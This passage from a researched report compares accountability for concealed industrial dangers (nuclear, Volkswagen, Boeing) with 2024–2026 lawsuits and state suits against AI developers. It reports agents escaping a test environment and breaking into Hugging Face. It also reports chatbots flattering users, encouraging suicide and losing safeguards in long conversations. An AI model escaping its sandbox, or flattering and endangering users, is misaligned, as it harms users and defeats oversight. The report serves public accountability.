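Nobody was fined, and the dissenters were the first to lose their positions. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post as the hearing began. Curtis Haire, a manager in Idaho who testified that Shaw's office had censored safety reports, lost his position too, though officials denied that this was a reprisal. In autumn 1972, during the hearing, the AEC told its local boards to ignore the cooling question and license seventeen plants. The final rules, issued in December 1973, were only slightly stricter. An appeals court later upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down twenty plants or cut their power, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975) records. Shaw lost his job in 1973, after a new chair took reactor safety research away from him. The following year, Congress split the AEC and gave licensing to a separate Nuclear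 Regulatory Commission (NRC).

Larger tests in Idaho, which began in late 1978, suggested that emergency cooling worked better than the cautious calculations had assumed. The hearing had shown that the AEC claimed to know something it did not, and that its own experts had told it so, but it had not uncovered a known defect.

Some of the AEC critics' methods would not work on a private company, which, unlike a government body, does not have to answer Freedom of Information requests. The citizens' groups also got their hearing only because a reactor needs a licence, and no federal law requires one for training a frontier AI model. But Cherry's way of questioning would work on a company if some authority could make its staff appear. He had the memos and asked the specialists one by one whether they agreed with the official position. He and his colleagues did not need to know more than the specialists.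 Kendall admitted that he had started out unsure how the two main types of reactor differed, and he told the hearing that the laboratory scientists knew plenty but nobody was listening to them.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

The NRC inherited the power to punish companies that lied to it. The most serious test of that power came in 2002 at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on Lake Erie in Ohio run by a subsidiary of FirstEnergy. The water in the reactor contained boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel. The lid of the reactor vessel was made of that steel, about six inches thick, and 69 nozzles passed through it.

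In August 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, the NRC told operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a refuelling stop in late March. An earlier stop would have taken 45 days instead of 34, and the company would have had to buy more electricity from other suppliers. It sent the NRC five letters arguing that the plant was safe. The NRC had drafted an order to close the plant but settled for a shutdown in mid-February.

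In early March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* says they found it by chance. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick had been holding back the reactor's water, at about 2,000 pounds per square inch, and it had bulged and showed signs of cracking. If the lining had burst and the back-up systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. Nobody was hurt and no radiation escaped, but NRC analysts later rated the event a serious precursor to a meltdown.

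According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an audit for Congress, inspectors from the NRC, the plant's regulator, had known about acid deposits on the lid and in the plant's air monitors but did not realise what they meant. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less often.

Once the hole was found, investigators could compare the company's letters with the plant's own records. NRC rules require everything a licensee submits to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". FirstEnergy's subsidiary admitted in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006) that its employees had knowingly broken this rule. In 1996 one engineer noted that the steps for controlling acid corrosion "cannot be fully implemented" on the lid, but in 2001 he approved a letter telling the NRC that the plant's inspections followed those steps. Another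 letter claimed the whole lid had been inspected in 1996, but his own videotape showed this was impossible. The company's calculation that a meltdown was very unlikely relied on the same false claim.

In its *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005), the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, then the largest in its history. Of this, $5 million was for operating the reactor with a leak, and the rest was for four related violations, two of them for inaccurate records or statements. The law allowed a fine of about $75 million for the leak alone, but the NRC took account of how much the long shutdown had already cost the company. In January 2006 the subsidiary agreed to pay another $28 million, including $4.35 million for community projects, and prosecutors agreed not to charge it if it cooperated until the end of the year.

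The people convicted received light sentences. A jury convicted David Geisen, a former employee, in 2007. He received four months' home confinement and three years' probation, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). Another jury convicted Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer responsible for cleaning the lid in 2000. He received three years' probation and a $4,500 fine, according to the NRC's *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Approves Settlement in Siemaszko Case* (2009). Jurors acquitted a contractor, and prosecutors charged no senior executive.

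To bring these cases, prosecutors had to prove that the employees knew their statements to the NRC were false. They did not have to show that anyone had been hurt, or estimate how likely a meltdown had been. This avoids the problem that defeated Walter Wagner when he tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider, because a lie about a danger has already happened even if the disaster has not. But the employees made those statements in answer to specific written questions from the NRC. If it had never asked about the nozzles, there might have been no false letters to prosecute, even with the same corrosion.

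The fines were also a weak deterrent. A Justice Department official said the penalty reflected the revenue the company had gained by misleading the NRC (Department of Justice, *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million*, 2006). A penalty equal to the gain deters a company only if it expects to be caught every time. Repairing the hole and replacing the lost power cost FirstEnergy $600 million (Claims Journal, 2008), about eighteen times the two penalties combined. An AI developer that lied about a safety test might face no such bill, because a bad test result does not break any equipment.

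### Volkswagen on the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American pollution tests because their software could detect a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the official procedure, the software turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it reduced them, and the cars released up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The agency tested only a few dozen cars a year after they went on sale, and neither those tests nor the manufacturers' own had revealed a problem.

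The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, uncovered Volkswagen's emissions cheating without looking for fraud. It commissioned West Virginia University to test a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 on real roads, as described in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The engineers drove the cars with portable instruments on board. According to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times as much.

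The researchers published these results in 2014 but could not tell why the cars were so dirty. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars to update their software. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) tested them again, found that they were still too dirty, and kept asking questions. Federal and state officials then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels until it explained the excess emissions. In September 2015, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained a "defeat device", which the Clean Air Act bans.

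Strictly speaking, people had probably been hurt by then. Researchers at MIT and Harvard estimated that the extra pollution from the American cars would cause about 59 early deaths. But nobody could say whose deaths they were, so no family could have sued as the Cipollones did. Regulators did not need the estimate, because the software itself was illegal. They also controlled whether Volkswagen could sell next year's cars.

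### The warnings inside Boeing

Boeing also had a duty to tell its regulator the truth, but the problems with its 737 MAX airliner became public only after two crashes had killed 346 people. The plane's MCAS system automatically pushed the nose down when a fuselage sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the plane towards the ground repeatedly.

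People inside Boeing had seen parts of the danger years earlier. A congressional investigation found that in 2012 a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked colleagues whether the plane was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, learned that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than he had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. The FAA was not told, and airline manuals did not mention the system.

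Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018. FAA analysts then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Boeing gave Forkner's messages to prosecutors in February 2019. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed the next month, and the public did not see the messages until October. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022.

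The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, some of whom knew about the concerns but did not pass them on. It also never required Boeing to answer in writing about a particular weakness, as the NRC did with FirstEnergy. An outsider with instruments would probably have found nothing. A Volkswagen polluted on every journey, so one drive with the right equipment could expose it, but MCAS was dangerous only when a sensor failed, and a 737 MAX could fly normally for months.

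An AI catastrophe would probably resemble the MCAS problem more than the Volkswagen one. A system might behave well in ordinary use and fail only in rare circumstances, and outsiders would have to guess which ones to test. They can test the AI models that companies release, but usually not those used only inside the company. Some new laws require frontier AI developers to describe their safety practices truthfully, so a developer could be punished for a false description before any disaster. But no one can yet make a developer's engineers answer questions at a public hearing like the one in 1972.

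### Concealment that nobody found

These cases cannot show how often companies are caught in time, because historians can study a concealment only if someone exposed it or it ended in disaster. If a hidden danger never causes an accident and the company's papers stay in its files, nobody knows there was anything to study. At Davis-Besse, some employees had known since 1996 that acid was being left on the lid. If workers had not been repairing that nozzle, the public might have learned of the hole from an accident, or perhaps not at all.

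Regulators can estimate how much they are missing by checking every company, including those nobody suspects. After Volkswagen's admission, the British government tested 37 popular diesel models on the road. None met the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, though investigators found no other manufacturer using software like Volkswagen's. Most of the excess came from legal gaps in the test rules, which regulators had not measured until the scandal forced them to. Such a survey would be much harder for a danger like MCAS, because the testers would need to know which failure to simulate.

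## What have the chatbot lawsuits put on the record?

AI developers already face lawsuits from injured people, as the cigarette makers did. Since 2024, parents have sued over children who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and people affected by two shootings have sued over what the attackers had typed into ChatGPT. These plaintiffs have injuries of their own, so a judge is unlikely to dismiss their cases for lack of standing, the ground on which the appeals court rejected Walter Wagner's. If the cases last long enough, the plaintiffs' lawyers can demand a developer's internal files.

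### The Character.AI case

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users chat with invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, which had licensed the technology. Her lawyers say it was the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company.

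Character Technologies asked for dismissal, arguing mainly that a chatbot's output is speech that users have a First Amendment right to receive, and that strict product liability doesn't apply because the app is a service, not a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), she ruled that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She treated the app as a product because Garcia's claims concerned particular design features.

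Lawyers disagree about how much Judge Conway's ruling settled. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written for defendants, treats the product question as open. That is the safer reading for anyone planning a later case, because Conway ruled at a stage when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, and one federal trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts. She also refused to let the company appeal early, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

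In January 2026, before any jury had heard the evidence, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Documents exchanged in discovery usually stay private unless someone files them in court or shows them at trial, so a confidential settlement before trial can keep them from becoming public. Rose Cipollone's suit had put the tobacco companies' papers before a jury, and Minnesota had made public access to them part of its settlement. A grieving parent has less bargaining power than a state and good reasons to accept money and privacy.

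The suit may still have changed the product. In late 2025, before the settlement, Character.AI barred users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over their son Adam, who had died by suicide that April at 16. They had his chat logs, which were better evidence than any early smoker had at the outset. They allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, and that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times and that he had tried to get around its safeguards. It said that, so far as his death had any single cause, the cause was his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or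 improper use" of ChatGPT, according to the filing as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project brought seven more suits on 6 November 2025. Four concerned people who had killed themselves, and three came from survivors who said that ChatGPT had fed their delusions. One of the four, 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, told ChatGPT early one morning that it was time to end his life, and it replied with an affectionate farewell, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law-journal article.

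All eight cases concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and harms in or after April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs in the November suits say OpenAI released it too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree. They have yet to prove this. But OpenAI has admitted something similar about an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model had begun to flatter users indiscriminately. The company wrote publicly that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, and that it had gone ahead because the trial users liked it. This admission became public without a court order, and it remains some of the clearest evidence of how OpenAI weighed a warning against a popular product.

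In December 2025 the plaintiffs' claims expanded to include violence against others. That August, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Greenwich, Connecticut, had killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her heirs sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). Soelberg's estate filed a separate federal suit a few weeks later.

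By October 2026 the plaintiffs included James Gates, a North Carolina man who alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her in April for lack of evidence. The parents of a woman with epilepsy had also sued, claiming that ChatGPT drew up the schedule she followed to come off the medication that was keeping her alive (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

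### Two shootings

On 10 February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. In April, victims' families filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI has said that it closed the account in June 2025 and considered contacting the Canadian police, but decided that the messages did not meet its threshold. In September thirty more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints accusing executives of protecting the company's public image at the expense of public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

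The other group of cases arose from an attack at Florida State University in April 2025, in which a gunman killed two people. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of the victims, says that ChatGPT told the accused what kind of shooting attracts national attention and that it "either defectively failed to connect the dots" or never had the ability to recognise the threat. One of her claims is negligent entrustment, which lawyers more often use against someone who lends a car or a gun to a person plainly unfit to have it.

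The families suing in Florida say that the system failed to detect the danger, while those suing in British Columbia say that it detected the danger and that people at OpenAI then chose not to act.

### Claims and defences

Most of the plaintiffs rely on strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. Under one common test, a product has a design defect if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Under another, it has a defect if its risks outweigh its benefits, and jurors consider whether the maker could have used a safer design. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of a risk it knew about. The plaintiffs also claim negligence, which does require proof of carelessness. Four of the families also claim that ChatGPT's conduct broke a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

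OpenAI's broadest defence, made in its filings, is that ChatGPT is a "software-based service" and not a product. Judges have split over the same argument in suits against social-media companies, and some have examined an app feature by feature. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that a ruling for OpenAI on this point would be "dispositive", but that goes too far, because the negligence claims would survive. The families would lose their strict-liability claims, which are easier to prove. They might also lose some evidence, such as the alerts for parents that OpenAI added after the Raines sued. California lets jurors in strict-liability cases, but not in negligence cases, treat a safety feature added after an accident as proof that the earlier design was defective.

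Developers could also argue that nobody designed the harmful replies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that when a generative AI system does something, its makers cannot say precisely why. The plaintiffs focus on choices that people did make, objecting to ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, its humanlike manner, and its tendency to prolong conversations. An engineer can remove any of these features without understanding why the model produced a particular word.

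The shooting cases raise the question of duty, because American law seldom requires anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. California made an exception in 1976 for psychotherapists, who must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient threatens. It is unsettled whether that exception covers a company whose staff have read a threat in a chat. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the university shooting. It argued that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information from it, and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Field (2026).

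OpenAI has also argued that the federal suit by Soelberg's estate should give way to the state case over his mother's death. Judge Richard Seeborg rejected that argument on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged paranoia that led to a killing is a different question from whether it encouraged paranoia that led to a suicide, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

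### The docket in December 2026

On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, joined twelve of the California cases under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and legal arguments in similar suits from different counties. According to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), OpenAI supported the move. The Raines, who had sued first, and the bank acting for Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it. Murphy also paused every case until a trial judge took over, which halted OpenAI's attempts to have claims thrown out and the plaintiffs' motions to force it to hand over documents.

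In August, six months later, Judge Ethan Schulman was still choosing leaders for the plaintiffs' legal team, appointing four co-lead counsel, a liaison and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Schulman had not publicly ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product, no jury had heard any of the cases, and no trial date had been publicly reported. The 37 Tumbler Ridge complaints and the Florida cases are in federal courts and are not part of this group.

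The plaintiffs' lawyers expect to question at least 20 OpenAI employees under oath and to collect terabytes of records, including safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. If they succeed, the cases could make internal records about GPT-4o public, as the tobacco suits did for cigarettes. So far, the public has mostly seen users' conversations, OpenAI's statements, and allegations about what the internal documents contain. Some of the company's documents have come out through commercial litigation.

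### What the social-media cases show

Plaintiffs can win without settled science. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had broken the state's consumer-protection law by misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children, and set penalties of $375 million. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their apps compulsively since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. In August Meta reached a settlement with state attorneys general that *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) calls a landmark. Two months later eight states sued OpenAI, making similar claims about children's safety.

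Scientists still disagree about how much social media harms adolescents in general. A 2023 review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. Some researchers think the effect on girls is large, while others find an average effect close to zero.

Neither jury had to resolve that dispute. The New Mexico jurors considered whether Meta's statements had been misleading, and the Los Angeles jurors considered whether the apps had been a substantial factor in one person's suffering. The jurors could rely on the companies' internal messages and on her history, whereas the states' tobacco suits had needed epidemiology.

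The drawback is that each plaintiff's private life becomes evidence. In September 2026 lawyers in the next round of California trials argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Chatbot defendants will have similar material. Soelberg had gone through a divorce and struggled with alcohol long before he used ChatGPT. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. The prospect of such evidence may be why Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, stresses in its announcement of the suit that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death.

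A verdict also establishes less than a cohort study does, and a settlement establishes even less. A verdict means that jurors thought it more likely than not that a product harmed one person, and a second jury could decide the next case differently.

### Counting harm across users

OpenAI's best-known figure on this subject is its 2025 estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in any given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million weekly users, that is about 1.35 million people. The figure does not measure harm, because people already in despair may turn to a chatbot, and some may feel better afterward. Outsiders cannot check it, because OpenAI's own software classified the conversations. It is still useful in court, because a company that estimates it has more than a million such users each week will struggle to argue that any particular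 one was unforeseeable.

Chatbots' effect on suicide is hard to separate from the ordinary suicide rate. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the same rate, about 81,000 of them will do so in a year even if ChatGPT has no effect. A 1% increase would mean about 800 more deaths, many times the number in all the lawsuits, but nobody would notice it in national statistics. If ChatGPT instead prevented some suicides by persuading people to call a helpline, nobody would notice a 1% decrease either. Doll and Hill didn't have this problem when they studied smoking, because it multiplied the risk of lung cancer many times.

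Experiments help only a little. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different types of conversation. The heaviest users reported more loneliness and dependence on it. But participants decided how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial was also too small to show whether chatbot use affects suicide rates, since at ordinary American rates about 0.01 suicides would be expected among 981 people in four weeks.

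Researchers could get better evidence with Doll and Hill's methods. They could run a case-control study of suicides, comparing chatbot conversations instead of smoking histories, or a cohort study of millions of users. Doll and Hill needed no data from cigarette companies, but these researchers would need the developers' chat logs. They would also have to protect the privacy of the dead and the living, and separate the chatbot's effect from the distress that led people to use it.

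### From chatbot deaths to catastrophe

The chatbot cases are relevant to catastrophic risks chiefly because they can show outsiders how a company behaves when it knows of a danger. The people who decide whether to release a flattering model despite testers' doubts may also decide whether to release one that could help somebody make a weapon. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and introduced new protections. Habib died the following spring, and according to the Focal, his family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he asked whether he should kill himself. If discovery confirms this, it will be evidence of how well OpenAI fixes a fault it has admitted.

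The evidence is more relevant to some types of catastrophe than others. If someone used a chatbot to plan an attack that would kill thousands, the developer would have to spot the plan, pass it to a person with authority, and call the police in time to prevent it. The Tumbler Ridge case tested those same steps, and the process failed at the last one, so the shooting is directly relevant to the danger of misuse. It is much less relevant to the danger of a system escaping its developer's control, because preventing that depends on different tests, security measures and staff.

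The lawsuits do not show how likely harm is, even from misuse, because the number of suits depends on how many people use a chatbot and how many lawyers are looking for clients. A developer with few customers and a reckless research programme might never be sued.

Other industries have learned that small harms can be a poor guide to large ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A panel led by James Baker, the former Secretary of State, found that BP had taken its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were managing the risk of fires and explosions. Falls and cuts have different causes from explosions, so a drop in those injuries did not mean that an explosion was less likely. Similarly, a developer could make its chatbot gentler with unhappy teenagers without becoming safer in any other respect.

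According to Daily Journal, Judge Seeborg wrote that liability for failing to warn depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. He was comparing two deaths on the same day, both of which the families blame on one man's conversations with one model. The risks of a teenager's suicide and of an AI system disabling a power grid differ far more. Federal rules of evidence also generally stop a plaintiff from using a company's past wrongs to prove that it acted the same way again, although those wrongs can help prove that it knew of a danger.

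After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI said that it had changed its rules for contacting the police. Companies often correct a known risk after people have been hurt. This correction came too late for the people in the school, though it could still help later users. After a catastrophe, a correction might come too late for everyone it was meant to protect.

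## Can states and campaigners stop dangerous AI development through the courts?

The families in the chatbot cases are suing over deaths that have already happened. Between June and November 2026, ten American states and four nonprofit groups also sued AI developers, and all asked judges to restrict how the companies build or test new models. The disaster that most worries the nonprofits has not happened, so these cases depend on laws that do not require a victim.

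### Why a state needs no victim

A state attorney general, unlike a private plaintiff, enforces the law on behalf of the public and so can act before anyone is hurt, much as a prosecutor can charge a drunk driver who has not hit anyone. Against AI developers, attorneys general have relied mostly on public nuisance law and on the consumer-protection, trade-practice and securities rules that punish misleading claims.

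According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, a claim or omission is deceptive under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The state does not have to produce a customer who believed the claim. A company that knew or should have known it was misleading people can owe up to $10,000 for each violation.

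California's unfair competition law, section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code, covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Until 2004 anyone could sue under it on the public's behalf, and some lawyers used it to demand settlements from thousands of garages and restaurants over trivial infractions. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which lets private people sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice. The attorney general can sue without showing such a loss, and only public prosecutors can collect the law's civil penalties.

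Public nuisance law is much older. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co.* (1907), the U.S. Supreme Court let Georgia seek an injunction against two smelters just over the border whose fumes were killing its forests. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that a state has its own interest in its land and air, separate from its landowners' interests. A private person can usually sue over a public nuisance only by showing a special injury, different from everyone else's.

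Judges disagree about how far nuisance law extends to products. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies must help pay to make homes safe from lead paint because they had promoted it for interiors knowing it was dangerous. The ten cities and counties that sued did not have to prove whose paint was in a particular house. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that nuisance law does not cover the marketing of a lawful product.

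### New York's case against Exxon

New York has used deception law against a company accused of hiding a global danger, and lost. After the 2015 stories about Exxon's climate research, the state's attorney general subpoenaed the company under the Martin Act, a 1921 securities law that lets the state punish misleading statements to investors without proving intent to deceive or that any investor relied on them. Exxon handed over millions of pages of documents.

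By the time the state sued, in October 2018, its case had shifted from whether Exxon had hidden the science to whether it had misled investors about its "proxy cost", a price per ton of carbon dioxide that the company said it built into its plans to allow for future climate rules. Exxon had said publicly that this price would reach as much as $80 a ton by 2040 in wealthy countries, but for years its internal guidance for individual projects had stopped at $40. Exxon answered that it used the higher figure to forecast demand for oil and gas and the lower one to estimate what climate rules might cost a particular project.

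Justice Barry Ostrager heard the case without a jury and ruled for Exxon in December 2019. The state's lawyers had dropped their two common-law fraud claims during closing arguments. On the remaining claims, Ostrager found that they had not proved that any of Exxon's statements would have misled a reasonable investor. The state's expert witnesses did badly under cross-examination, and its lawyers called no investor who claimed to have been misled, although they had said they would. Ostrager wrote that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", and stressed that he was not excusing Exxon's contribution to global warming.

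New York lost its Martin Act case against ExxonMobil, even though the Act made it about as easy to win as a deception case can be, because the state had to show that a statement was false and that it mattered to the people who heard it. A company that accurately describes a dangerous activity has deceived nobody. Cigarette makers denied for decades that smoking was dangerous, but several AI executives have said in public that their technology could destroy civilisation, so a state would struggle to prove that they hid that danger. It would have a better chance of proving that a specific assurance was false, such as a promise that the company tests its models in a secure environment.

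### Florida's suit and its September motion

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Attorney General James Uthmeier filed the case in Highlands County against five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, whom he wants to hold personally liable. Four of the ten counts fall under the state's deceptive-practices act. The rest are negligence, gross negligence, two strict-liability claims, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

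Florida's case against OpenAI is mostly about past conduct. The state Attorney General's Office accuses the company of advertising ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and reliable for almost any task, although it gave false answers, encouraged self-harm and advised people who were planning violence. It also accuses OpenAI of claiming to test its models adequately while undermining safety to make money. That accusation could matter for catastrophic risks too, because lawyers could compare OpenAI's public account of its testing with its internal records for any kind of model. In the defective design claim, the state's lawyers argue that OpenAI released its product even though its leaders believed that it might wipe out humanity.

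The Next Web put the possible penalties in the billions of dollars, but the total depends on what a judge counts as a violation. ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, and a million violations at the maximum rate would cost OpenAI $10 billion. If the judge instead counted each misleading advertisement, the total would be far smaller.

The orders that Uthmeier requested in June concerned misleading claims, warnings and children's data, and none mentioned the development of new models. On 28 September he filed a 39-page motion for a temporary injunction. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), he asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party guardrails and approval. He also asked the court to bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT, restrict the collection of children's data, and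 forbid OpenAI to misrepresent ChatGPT's safety, pretend that ChatGPT has human attributes, or let it prolong conversations to keep users engaged.

Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* lists several statements by OpenAI's own leaders that Uthmeier used as evidence. Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, had said there was "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, and that the company was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without "an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control.

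Florida's lawyers wrote that the defendants had "publicly endorsed" the injunction, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. That was an overstatement, because Altman had called for the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied to the motion that the company wanted policies covering "the entire AI industry – not just one company". The leaders' statements would still make it hard for OpenAI to call the danger unforeseeable, but they are weaker evidence of how close it is.

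The law Florida is relying on may not support the ban on new models. The state's act applies to trade or commerce, which it defines as advertising, soliciting, offering or distributing goods and services. Training a model that OpenAI has not yet offered to anyone does not clearly count as any of these. Tom's Hardware also notes that injunctions under the provision Florida cites are "effective throughout the state", whereas OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. Judges also try to match an injunction to the wrong the plaintiff has proved. A judge who decided that OpenAI had misled Florida's parents could order it to correct its advertising or keep children off ChatGPT, but supervising its research would go much further.

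Florida has one advantage over a private plaintiff. Uthmeier argues that under the Florida act he needs to show only a "clear legal right" to the order, which he can do by showing that he will probably win the case. He says he does not have to show that irreparable harm is likely, as he would in federal court. If the court agrees, it will not have to estimate the odds of a catastrophe.

The case will also stay in state court. OpenAI tried to move it to federal court, but Florida had brought only state-law claims and expressly disclaimed any federal ones. Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

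Three days before Uthmeier filed his motion, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. OpenAI can end the pause whenever it likes, whereas Florida wants an outsider to decide. Still, the pause may make an emergency order look unnecessary. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

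### The eight states

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, when hundreds of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 4 August, a coalition of 15 states led by Iowa wrote to OpenAI, complaining that it had "failed to confirm" that its supposedly isolated environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The coalition demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the tests until it could show that they were safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The states could not enforce these demands without going to court.

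On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints and noted that the states share the same lawyers. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe, especially for children. They cite examples of ChatGPT encouraging suicide, helping with violence and giving dangerous medical advice. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Montana brings a claim under its privacy law.

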